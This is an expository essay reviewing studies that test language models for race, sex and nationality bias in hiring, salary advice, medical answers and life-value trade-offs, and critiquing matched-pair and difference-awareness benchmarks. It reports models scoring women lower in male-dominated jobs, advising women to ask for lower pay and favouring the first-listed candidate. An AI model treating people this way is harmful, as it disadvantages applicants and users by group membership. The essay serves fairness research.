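Researchers who use artificial résumés avoid these faults by assuming what the job requires. That assumption is debatable in two of the cases that Castleman and colleagues count as common errors. In one, the better candidate's summary adds that she is driven by "a technical curiosity and passion" for new technology. Six of nine models declined to choose between her and an otherwise equal candidate. An experienced recruiter might also ignore such a sentence, since anyone can write it. In the other, one candidate has a computer science degree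 from Harvard and his rival lists no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose. But the advertisement asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the models may have been right if the rival's experience was good enough.

The method also can't test how a model weighs different strengths. In each of its pairs, one applicant has everything the other has, which rules out pairs like the two teaching applicants who scored 9 and 5 in opposite subjects. Real applicants usually differ in this way, and Young thought evaluators' own values would enter into such comparisons. Real résumés are also messier. When the researchers adapted some from an online forum, accuracy for software engineers fell by an average of nine percentage points. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a language model rewriting a résumé to change someone's sex or age may accidentally make the person sound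 more or less capable.

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models a college that always admits the most able, in a society with two identical groups. Attending college makes people more likely to become or remain able, and each generation passes its position to the next. Luck alone sometimes puts one group ahead, but the gap eventually closes. If the leading group also gets even a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts, the gap can become permanent. Every admission in the model is correct on merit, so the college would pass even a perfect test of its individual choices.

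An evaluator can sometimes correct a biased measure. If tutoring has inflated rich applicants' test scores, Singh and colleagues advise the admissions officer to state the likely range of ability at a given score for a rich applicant and for a poor one, rather than simply subtract points, so that others can examine and dispute the estimate. Joseph and colleagues likewise allow the relation between scores and success to differ between populations. If the scores understate the ability of women or of Black applicants, the selector must know an applicant's sex or race to make the same correction.

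## Ignoring protected traits: what matched-pair tests measure

Many people consider a selector neutral, and therefore fair, if it ignores race and sex. For a language model, ignoring a trait can mean either blindness or invariance. Blindness requires that nobody tell the model an applicant's sex. Invariance requires that the model's output stay the same when the applicant's sex changes. An employer can try to make a model blind by deleting names and pronouns from applications. Testing for invariance requires running the model twice on the same application, once with the name Daniel and once with the name Maria.

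A model can meet the blindness standard and fail the invariance standard, or the reverse. If Maria's application mentions that she captained a women's hockey team, a model that isn't given her name can still mark her down for being a woman. Another model might be given her name and still score her exactly as it would a man. Most people who ask for neutrality probably want invariance, because an applicant loses nothing if the model has information about her sex but doesn't use it. Blindness is easier to promise, but a blind model can't correct for a test that understates women's ability.

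Counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, goes further than invariance. It requires that a decision about someone be the same as if that person had had a different protected trait, holding fixed only the features that the trait does not influence. In a matched-pair test, a tester gives a model two cases that differ only in the trait or a sign of it. The standard seems to match this test less closely than Yashwant and colleagues suggest when they say that it maps onto the test almost directly. If Maria has six years of experience because her trade used to refuse women, she might have had eight as a man. A matched-pair test would compare her with a man who has six, while counterfactual fairness would compare her with one who has eight. A model that ranked people purely by experience would pass the test but violate the standard.

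### What a résumé reveals without a name

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured how much nine freely downloadable models could infer about applicants' backgrounds from résumés without names. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a closing section about community activities and interests. The versions suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with clues that ranged from explicit to faint. All 620 versions listed English as the only language, because earlier researchers had concluded that the languages section revealed people's backgrounds.

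The models had the option to answer that they couldn't tell, but they named the intended background 76% of the time overall, and every time when the clues were explicit. With faint clues, the rate ranged from 9% for one model to 69% for another. An employer can automatically delete a name or a list of languages, but clues like these appear throughout ordinary sentences, and cutting the whole section would also remove things that applicants want to mention.

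A model that can infer a trait doesn't necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao asked models for suitability scores out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. This is reassuring about the scores, but it is weak evidence about rejections, because every résumé met all the essential requirements and most of the models shortlisted everyone. Applicants close to the cut-off might fare differently.

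Wording can reveal a person's sex even when the facts don't. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and varied the applicant's sex. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs, a separate program still identified the intended sex 81% of the time. An employer who deleted the names from these résumés would still be comparing different descriptions of similar careers.

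Removing names works when nothing else gives the trait away. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) found that 22 models favoured CVs with women's names, and that the preference disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names. But Rozado had instructed models to write the CVs without any sign of sex and then attached the names at random. Real applicants write their own CVs, and their hobbies, schools and phrasing can reveal their sex even without a name.

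### From job advertisements to language models

Economists developed the matched-pair test to study human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago under distinctively White or Black names. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), White names received 50% more callbacks, with a callback rate of about 9.7% compared with 6.5% for Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The method is persuasive because the researchers control the résumés, whereas a gap between real applicants could always reflect differences in qualifications that the data don't show.

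Language models are easier to test than employers, who would be suspicious if they received the same résumé twice under different names. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude 2.0 make 70 kinds of decision about invented people, varying their age, sex and race. The model sometimes discriminated in a group's favour and sometimes against it, and careful instructions reduced both.

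Gao and colleagues closely followed the design of Kline, Rose and Walters. They asked fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to giving an applicant a phone interview. Each of 6,006 real job advertisements came with four pairs of invented applicants, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models saw one applicant at a time.

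Only pairs with two different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. That difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The two smallest gaps among the nine could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

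The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 Mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' training caused it, but their comparison includes only one earlier model and thirteen later ones.

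The average gap can also be small even when names often change decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, so most cancelled out and left a gap of 3 percentage points. The average suggests a slight preference for Black applicants, but all 3,643 pairs fail the standard of invariance. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with race, because a model this sensitive might also answer differently for two White names. A tester could check this by comparing White names with one another.

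Artificial tests can make a model look fairer than it would be in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions against bias, which had seemed to work in earlier tests, failed once the hiring task included realistic details. The resulting differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men in every model and scenario. Instructions were also unreliable in the PNAS study, where asking for neutrality between the sexes changed little and asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

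Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which it converts text. They looked for directions in which these numbers shift with an applicant's race or sex, and neutralised those directions while the model judged candidates. The remaining gaps were typically under 1% and always under 2.5%, and the models largely kept their other abilities. This method comes closer to blindness than deleting names does, because it may also suppress what the model has inferred from a hockey team or a hobby. It can do so only if the model encodes those clues in the same directions that the researchers found using their own examples.

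### Why the results point in different directions

The PNAS study seems to contradict the finding that recent models favour women. It tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, the models scored women about 2.7% lower than men. In a simulation of hiring for these occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, the models scored women higher than men by about the same percentage as they scored them lower in the first group. The average difference across all 98 occupations was close to zero.

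Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that he thinks this explains why earlier studies disagreed. A model might look fair on average but be unfair in every occupation, and the average depends on which occupations the researchers chose. A model that penalises female mechanics and male nurses could therefore pass an audit that reports a single figure for all jobs.

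The choice of occupations can't be the whole explanation, however. The 22 models Rozado tested favored women in all 70 occupations, although for carpenters the difference was small enough to be chance. They favored women more strongly in occupations that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48. The models may both favor women in general and match people to jobs by stereotype. In male-dominated occupations these two tendencies oppose each other, and which is stronger could depend on the model and on how the tester asks.

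The general preference may come from training that developers intended to remove bias. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models on applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The researchers suspect that this training caused the preference but could not confirm it. Their suspicion is more plausible because the comparison of models before and after such training found much larger effects of race and sex afterwards. An earlier version of the PNAS study, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), also fits this explanation. It reported that the models of the time discriminated against women and did not mention an advantage in female-dominated occupations.

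Results also depend on the form of the question. When the models Rozado tested chose between two CVs, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When the same models rated each CV on its own from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher on average. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues also asked models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, for scores and found a preference for women. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a yes or no instead and found a preference for men.

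An and colleagues also found that Black men did worse than other applicants with the same qualifications. A study can miss this if it tests race and sex separately. Suppose a model scores White men and White women at 80, Black men at 78 and Black women at 82. White and Black applicants both average 80, so a test of race alone shows no gap. A test of sex alone shows a 2-point advantage for women, which comes entirely from the Black applicants. An evaluator has to report scores for all four groups to show that Black men score lowest.

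The way a tester indicates sex can change the result. Rozado's models chose women 56.9% of the time, and adding a line that stated the applicant's sex raised that to 58.9%. In the PNAS study, models recommended lower pay for women when the applicant's sex was stated directly. When only a name indicated it, five of the six still did so in occupations with a wide pay gap, but GPT-5.4 recommended higher pay for women. A finding about stated sex therefore may not hold when only a name indicates it, as is usual in the applications employers see.

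### Gaps that the test itself creates

Some apparent bias comes from the order in which a tester lists the applicants. Suppose a model picks the first of two applicants 70% of the time, whatever their names are. If the tester always lists the White name first, White applicants win 70% of the comparisons and Black applicants 30%, which looks like a racial gap of 40 points. If the tester repeats every comparison in the reverse order, White applicants win 30% of the repeats. Over both orders, each group wins 50%.

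The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, which would have produced a false gap of 27 points in favor of men if the men had always come first. Rozado avoided this by presenting each pair twice with the names swapped. The preference for the first candidate was about twice as large as the preference for women, and 21 of the 22 models preferred the first candidate. When neutral labels replaced the names, the models also slightly preferred "Candidate A" to "Candidate B", by 52.3% to 47.7%.

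Averaging over both orders removes the order effect from the measurement, but not from the model. If an employer listed applicants alphabetically and asked the model to choose, the model would still favour surnames from the start of the alphabet. An ethnic group whose surnames cluster near the end would be disadvantaged, and a balanced test of names would not detect this. Employers can avoid the problem by shuffling the list or running it in several orders.

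Forbidding ties can create an even more misleading gap. Chen and Xiao had models compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose, they selected minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones, the ratio that 28 wins against 72 would give, for example. When the models could call a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

If the tester forbids ties, a model that would call 95 of 100 pairs ties must still name a winner in each. Any slight preference, such as for the first applicant or the fuller description, can then decide almost every comparison. Chen and Xiao found signs of both preferences. Their models usually picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer résumés with an extra section, choosing them over those without one 65% of the time when the section was neutral and 59% to 63% when it suggested a background.

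Rozado, by contrast, argues that forced comparisons reveal biases that stay hidden when a model rates people one at a time. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and they seem right that it doesn't show how the models would judge an applicant's suitability. But if an employer makes a model pick one of two equal applicants, its forced choices will still determine who loses out, whatever causes them. It makes sense to test a model with the same options it will have in use, and to allow ties in both settings.

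Random variation in scores can also look like bias. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. If a CV scores 74 under Daniel's name and 71 under Maria's, the tester needs to know how much the score varies when the name stays the same. If it often varies by 3 points, one pair doesn't show bias, but a consistent 3-point gap over hundreds of pairs would.

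The investigation also found that the platforms scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. If a test uses a different text for each group, a preference for a writing style could therefore look like a preference for a group. Yashwant and colleagues advise using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style.

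### Whether anyone can change only the trait

These precautions all depend on a tester being able to change a person's race or sex and leave everything else alone. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that assuming this can make the test circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her objection with an employer who fires a woman for rejecting his sexual advances. To check whether he fired her because of her sex, we imagine her as a man. If we also imagine that the employer was attracted to this man, the firing still happens, and her sex seems to have made no difference. If we imagine that he was attracted only to women, there are no advances and no firing, so the firing depended on her sex.

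We can't choose between these imagined cases without first deciding whether losing a job because of someone's sexual attraction counts as losing it because of one's sex, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

The same difficulty arises with résumés. Suppose Maria has won a prize from a society of women engineers. If a tester puts a man's name on her résumé and keeps the prize, the applicant is puzzling. Deleting the prize gives the man a weaker record than hers, and replacing it with a prize open to everyone may give him a stronger one. The tester's choice depends on whether they consider the prize part of Maria's record as an engineer or part of what it means to be a woman in engineering. Tests that change only names avoid this problem in the text, but readers may still infer other differences between the applicants, because names can suggest age and social class as well as race.

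The best reply treats a matched-pair test as evidence of discrimination rather than as its definition. It relies on the motivational account of discrimination, which requires the trait to be one of the discriminator's reasons, though not necessarily the main one. On this account, the question is whether seeing Maria as a woman counted against her. Swapping names is one way to find out, and nobody has to construct a man who is otherwise identical to her.

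A model probably doesn't have reasons in this sense, but Karvonen and Marks's method offers a rough equivalent. It changes the model's internal representation of an applicant's sex without changing the text, including the mention of the prize. If Maria's score rises when the researchers neutralise that representation, the representation was lowering her score, whatever one thinks the prize is part of. Hu's objection still has some force, because researchers must choose the examples they use to identify the representation. They can at least check whether names, pronouns and hobbies all lead to the same one.

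However, the motivational account doesn't cover indirect discrimination, so someone who accepts it needs another standard to object to a model that marks down candidates for career gaps.

A tester can also avoid much of the objection by claiming less. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of replacing one set of names with another. No job requires a particular first name, so a model that responds to names is responding to something it should ignore. The applicant has a good complaint even if nobody can say whether race, class or familiarity explains the response. This approach won't work for the engineering prize, which may be real evidence of ability.

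Matched pairs can also miss discrimination. In another case from the Encyclopedia, an employer fires a woman because of her sex, but a senior manager would have fired her anyway for passing trade secrets to a competitor. She would have lost her job even if she were a man, yet the employer still discriminated. Similarly, if an applicant lacks a required licence, a model will reject her under any name, even if it would also have rejected her for being a woman. Testers learn most from applicants close to the line between acceptance and rejection, and very little when a model accepts or rejects everyone.

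### When the trait belongs to the user

The trait may belong to the person asking for help rather than to someone the model is judging. If a test asks what salary to request, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, invariance requires the model to suggest the same figure both times.

The PNAS study gives a better idea of the typical gap than the single example of $280,000 and $400,000, in which the woman's figure was 30% lower. When given the applicant's sex, its models recommended on average 1.6% less for women than for men with comparable records, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with an especially wide pay gap. The average is far below the actual pay gap between men and women, as Carrasco Farré points out, but it comes to almost $950 a year, and a user might take the lower recommendation for an objective estimate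 of what her work is worth.

Differences in treatment are harder to notice when users ask chatbots to write for them. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that ChatGPT, when asked to write résumés, made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger on average than those with male names, and then ranked the female applicants as less qualified. A woman would notice if the chatbot got her age wrong, but she is less likely to notice that a man with her record would have got a paragraph about leadership where she got one about helping colleagues, since she sees only her own version.

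In the PNAS study, giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the résumés they wrote for men and women more alike. A user can therefore partly protect herself by supplying more facts. But the models still showed bias when they evaluated the finished résumés, and she has no control over that.

Invariance is harder to apply to conversation than to hiring. Two answers to the same question usually differ a little even when the user's name stays the same, so a tester has to check whether answers differ more when the name changes. It is simplest to measure something definite, such as a salary figure or the number of careers a model suggests. A consistent difference isn't always a fault, since a good answer about medication may depend on the user's sex.

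### Trading lives in one country against lives in another

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used paired choices to study how language models value people's lives. They had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, and estimated a value for each outcome from the choices. They used Louis Thurstone's statistical model, in which the value of an outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome A has average μ₁ and spread σ₁, and outcome B has average μ₂ and spread σ₂, the probability of choosing A is Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ converts the result into a probability. Equal averages give 50%. If A's average is higher by the combined spread, √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the probability is about 84%.

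These values can be turned into exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. Under invariance the rate should be one, because changing the victims' nationality should make no difference. Mazeika and colleagues argued that models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as models get larger. The values changed little when the researchers translated or reworded the questions or added unrelated text.

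Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such values also stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models the choices either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of values stayed the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in country A as equal to ten in country B when asked directly, a change of that size would make the ten about four or about twenty-five.

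This is strong evidence against quoting an exchange rate as a fixed fact about a model, but it doesn't show that the models are unbiased. A model that values a life in one country at four lives in another still fails the standard, and so does a model whose valuation depends on whether it is writing an essay or a video script. To learn how a model would treat people in a particular use, an evaluator has to test it in that use.

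Trhlik and colleagues also asked models which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes" or more interesting culture. An earlier audit of GPT-4o Mini, based on 20.3 million choices, had found that it favoured the richer countries of the Global North, but on these questions of taste Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the French and Chinese models leaned towards the Global South. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned more towards the North when the question came without a task, and more towards the South when they were writing a video script. Most audits use questions without a task, so they probably make models look more favourable to rich countries than they are in ordinary use.

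Choices between lives raise the same doubt about forced answers as choices between résumés. A model that would rate two lives as equally valuable can't give that answer if it must pick A or B. If it picked at random, its choices would split evenly and the exchange rate would be one, so a lopsided rate reveals some tendency. But that tendency might be as slight as those behind the choices between Chen's and Xiao's résumés, and it might disappear if the model could answer that the lives count equally. The tendency would matter most in a system that distributes something scarce, such as emergency aid, where somebody has to come first. To test for it there, an evaluator could give the model two disasters with the same number of victims and the same needs, swap the countries, and check whether the aid moves with them.

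## When a difference between groups may affect the answer

A matched-pair test counts every difference in treatment as a failure, but identical treatment sometimes serves people badly. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams. According to *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*, the concern was that women could have more of the drug in their blood than men. A chatbot that tells everyone to start with 10 milligrams satisfies the standard of invariance but tells American women to take twice their recommended starting dose.

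Disability and religion provide similar cases. A blind applicant who takes a written test with software that reads text aloud may need extra time to show the same ability as other applicants. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clothing shop that forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. Under American law, the shop can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it may have to make an exception for a hijab.

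In all of these cases, people have the same claim, but meeting it requires treating them differently. Both patients want to sleep safely, and every applicant wants a fair chance to show what they can do. The shop's rule means one worker can't wear a hat, but it forces another to choose between her job and a religious duty. These cases suggest that a difference between groups may affect the answer if it changes what people need in order to get something they are equally entitled to, and if there is no better evidence about the individual.

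Whether a difference between groups may affect the answer depends on facts, which can be uncertain even in a plain case. *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem* cites an analysis which confirmed that women clear the drug more slowly but found no difference between the sexes in benefits or side effects. At the time of that paper, South Korea had not lowered the starting dose for women. *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, by contrast, cites zolpidem in support of more labels that distinguish between the sexes. Which dose is fair depends on the evidence. A good answer to an American woman would give the lower dose and perhaps mention the dispute.

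The use of race in medicine is a harder case. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of a waste product in the blood, and a widely used formula raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. A result below 60 can indicate chronic kidney disease, so the formula would have moved a Black patient from 55 to 64, out of the range that causes concern. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that this adjustment delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. The adjustment fails the condition because race was a crude substitute for muscle, which doctors can judge more directly.

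But leaving race out can also harm patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a formula that predicts the risk of bowel cancer partly from family history, which patients' records captured better for some races than for others. "No family history" should lower the estimated risk less for a group whose family history is recorded less reliably. Adjusting for race made the predictions more accurate and put more Black participants in the high-risk group. Here race corrects for a fault in the records, so the case for using it would disappear if the records improved. According to *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, critics of using race fear that doctors will judge individuals by group averages, while others fear that leaving it out will make predictions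 less accurate and hurt minority patients most.

A religious exemption can also disadvantage someone. In another of Wang's examples, a synagogue is allowed to limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, so a Presbyterian is excluded from the job because of religion. This meets the condition only if the equal claim belongs to religious communities, each of which may choose its own leaders. People who think every job should be open to everyone will disagree. A model asked what American law allows can answer correctly without resolving that disagreement, just as it can report that the US draft has applied only to men.

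### Testing whether models recognise relevant differences

Difference awareness is a model's ability to treat groups differently where the difference is relevant and alike where it is not. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 took identical treatment as the ideal. They also divided benchmarks into three types. Descriptive benchmarks contain questions of fact, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum. Normative benchmarks depend on a value that the tester should state, such as that equally qualified people should be equally likely to get a loan. More than half of the 37 were correlation benchmarks, which measure associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

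The researchers built four descriptive and four normative sets of 2,000 questions each. The descriptive sets cover religion by country, the make-up of occupations, American law and asylum. The normative sets ask which of two assumptions is more harmful, which of two insulting phrases is more harmful, whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid wearing something like a war bonnet. In each set, the right answer is one of two groups for 1,000 questions and to treat the groups the same for the other 1,000.

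Let A be the number of questions in the first thousand for which a model picks the right group, and W the number in the second thousand for which it picks a group when it shouldn't. The difference awareness score is A/1,000, and the contextual awareness score is A/(A + W). A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly singles out a group 200 times scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on each. A tester needs both scores because a model that singles out a group only ten times, always correctly, has a perfect contextual awareness score but a difference awareness score of 0.01.

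Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but no better difference awareness. The researchers also tried four common debiasing prompts, which gave models instructions such as "be unbiased" and "avoid stereotypes". These prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness, but also made them single out groups more often when they shouldn't.

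The descriptive results are more convincing evidence of a fault, because a wrong answer about asylum law is wrong whatever one's values. The normative sets contain judgments that many people reject, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept rather than average all eight. Some questions are also doubtful even if one accepts the values behind them. In one item based on the cultural set, the model must choose whether "a Turkish person" or "an atheist" should avoid wearing a nazar, an amulet against the evil eye. The official answer is the atheist, but many people are both Turkish and atheist.

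### What later tests found

Newer models do better on some of these questions, but their scores depend heavily on how the questions are presented. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 22 versions of the instructions in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, varying the labels on the answer options and whether the model explained itself before or after answering. On American law, GPT-5.5 scored 0.75 to 0.79 for difference awareness and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 to 0.86. On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 to 0.40 and Claude scored 0.51 to 0.64. On the questions about extra help to enter an occupation, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.83. A score from a single format is therefore weak evidence about a model, although Claude's lowest score on harmful assumptions was still higher than GPT-5.5's highest.

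Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models decide whether group membership mattered to a question before answering it. This approach gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. On the questions about extra help, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 76.8% to 89.7%.

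However, Luna got worse at the questions that called for equal treatment. The published figures imply that it got 44% of these right when it answered directly, and only 14% with the extra step. On this subject it tended to favour a group, which doesn't fit the theory. The theory fits the questions about harmful assumptions much better, since Luna's direct answers there were right for 97% of the equal-treatment questions and 17% of the others. When the researchers told the model which kind of question it faced, it got 86% of the questions about extra help right, so it mainly had trouble telling the two kinds apart.

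Debiasing prompts still make models worse at recognizing relevant differences between groups. When Zhang and colleagues followed Luna's first answers about extra help with one of three prompts, its difference awareness fell from 76.8% to an average of 24.8%, with individual scores of 63%, 6% and 5%. One of the prompts only repeated the question. The appendix links that prompt to the 6% score, but the results for other models suggest that it produced the 63% and that the two real debiasing instructions reduced correct recognition to 6% and 5%.

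Training may work better than prompting. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Llama 3 8B, only to judge whether a question called for recognising a group difference. Counting unusable answers as mistakes, it correctly judged 11.3% of the questions that called for equal treatment. After training on examples with explanations, it correctly judged 72.6% of them and did about as well as before on the rest. But training for correct answers alone sometimes led the model to give bad reasons. For example, it correctly answered that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but explained that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". The researchers found such cases and retrained the model on better explanations. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8%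 to 77.5%. This is stronger evidence than the improvement on the benchmark, because the training examples came from that benchmark.

Whether a model judges a difference relevant can also vary for reasons unrelated to the person concerned. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), researchers assigned a gender to the model itself and asked whether the patient's gender mattered in medical cases. Llama 3.1 8B judged the patient's gender relevant in none of the neurology cases when assigned the role of a woman, a third when assigned that of a man, and half when assigned no gender. GPT-4.1 judged it relevant in 16.7% of the neurology cases under all three conditions.

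### Who is likely to be chosen and who should be

Wang and colleagues used different questions to test facts and values. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) asked both kinds of question about the same two people. In one scenario, two equally qualified candidates compete for an interview for a technician's job. The researchers ask a model who is likely to be picked and, separately, who should be. A model could reasonably predict that the White candidate will be picked, because employers discriminate, and still hold that neither candidate deserves the interview more.

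Their Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark has 697 such scenarios in six fields, each with two candidates whose qualifications are identical. One candidate belongs to historically favoured groups and is usually a White man, while the other has a combination of disadvantaged traits, such as being a Black working-class woman. Most pairs differ in several traits at once, so the results can't show which trait affected the answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as favouring one candidate, favouring the other, or treating them equally, which includes declining to choose. A person who classified 720 of the answers without seeing the model's labels agreed with 98.8% of them.

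The benchmark's normative engagement rate is the share of scenarios in which the model treats the candidates equally when asked who should be chosen. The normative leakage rate is the same share when the model is asked who is likely to be chosen. The normative-descriptive separation is the engagement rate minus the leakage rate. A model that treats candidates equally in 80% of its decisions and 30% of its predictions has a separation of +0.50.

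Averaged over the six fields, the separation was +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, +0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6, +0.43 for GPT-OSS 120B, +0.42 for Mistral Large 3, +0.06 for Qwen3-32B and −0.14 for GPT-5.5. The table shows how often the Claude models and GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally.

| Field | Opus 4.6, should | Opus 4.6, likely | Sonnet 4.6, should | Sonnet 4.6, likely | GPT-5.5, should | GPT-5.5, likely |
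|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 100% | 5% | 100% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| Customer service | 100% | 2% | 100% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Content moderation | 100% | 28% | 99% | 19% | 100% | 99% |
| Education | 74% | 60% | 93% | 52% | 94% | 100% |
| Housing | 34% | 12% | 41% | 7% | 52% | 89% |
| Hiring | 15% | 3% | 41% | 26% | 56% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's score is negative because it almost never predicted that anyone else would discriminate. That is a real weakness if a user wants to know what a Black applicant is likely to face, but a mild one if an employer wants a recommendation. GPT-5.5 treated candidates equally in 84% of its own decisions on average, compared with 79% for Sonnet and 71% for Opus, so its negative score doesn't mean that it decides less fairly.

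The low figures for decisions about housing and hiring also need careful interpretation. In those fields, the instructions required the model to select one candidate, so it could treat the candidates equally only by disobeying. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average separation rose to +0.02. Wording also affected the rankings in a simplified version of the test, where removing the word "likely" from the request for a prediction moved Opus from first place to third.

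Separation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. When the models predicted unequal outcomes in education, Sonnet mostly predicted that the privileged candidate would do better, while Opus mostly predicted that the marginalised candidate would. These predictions can't both be right about the same scenarios, but either one adds to a model's separation. The benchmark is good at showing whether a model distinguishes between predicting and deciding, but testing how accurately it predicts discrimination would require comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

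When the models had to choose, all six favoured whoever came first, an order effect also seen in other matched-pair tests. To separate this from the effect of the traits, Bhargava and colleagues scored choices from +1, if a model always picked the privileged candidate, to −1, if it always picked the marginalised one, and averaged the scores for the two orders. In hiring, Sonnet scored +0.68 with the privileged candidate first and −0.91 with the marginalised candidate first. Its average of about −0.11 slightly favours the marginalised candidate. All six models favoured the marginalised candidate on average in hiring, with scores from −0.11 to −0.58. A score of −0.58 means a model picks the marginalised candidate about 79% of the time when it makes a choice. In housing, the averages ranged from −0.03 to −0.83.

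Whether this lean is a fault depends on the standard used to judge it. The researchers chose equal treatment as the target because the candidates' qualifications were identical, but they acknowledge that this choice is contested. Under some theories, including defences of affirmative action, a selector should prefer the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal.

### Preferring the disadvantaged candidate at equal merit

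Suppose Maria had eight years of experience, like Daniel, and was otherwise equally qualified. Choosing her because women are rare in the trade would not pass over a better candidate. The choice would have to rest on something other than merit, and a defender of the preference can say that helping to open the trade to women is a better basis than a coin toss. The harm account of discrimination may support this, since it gives priority to people who are badly off.

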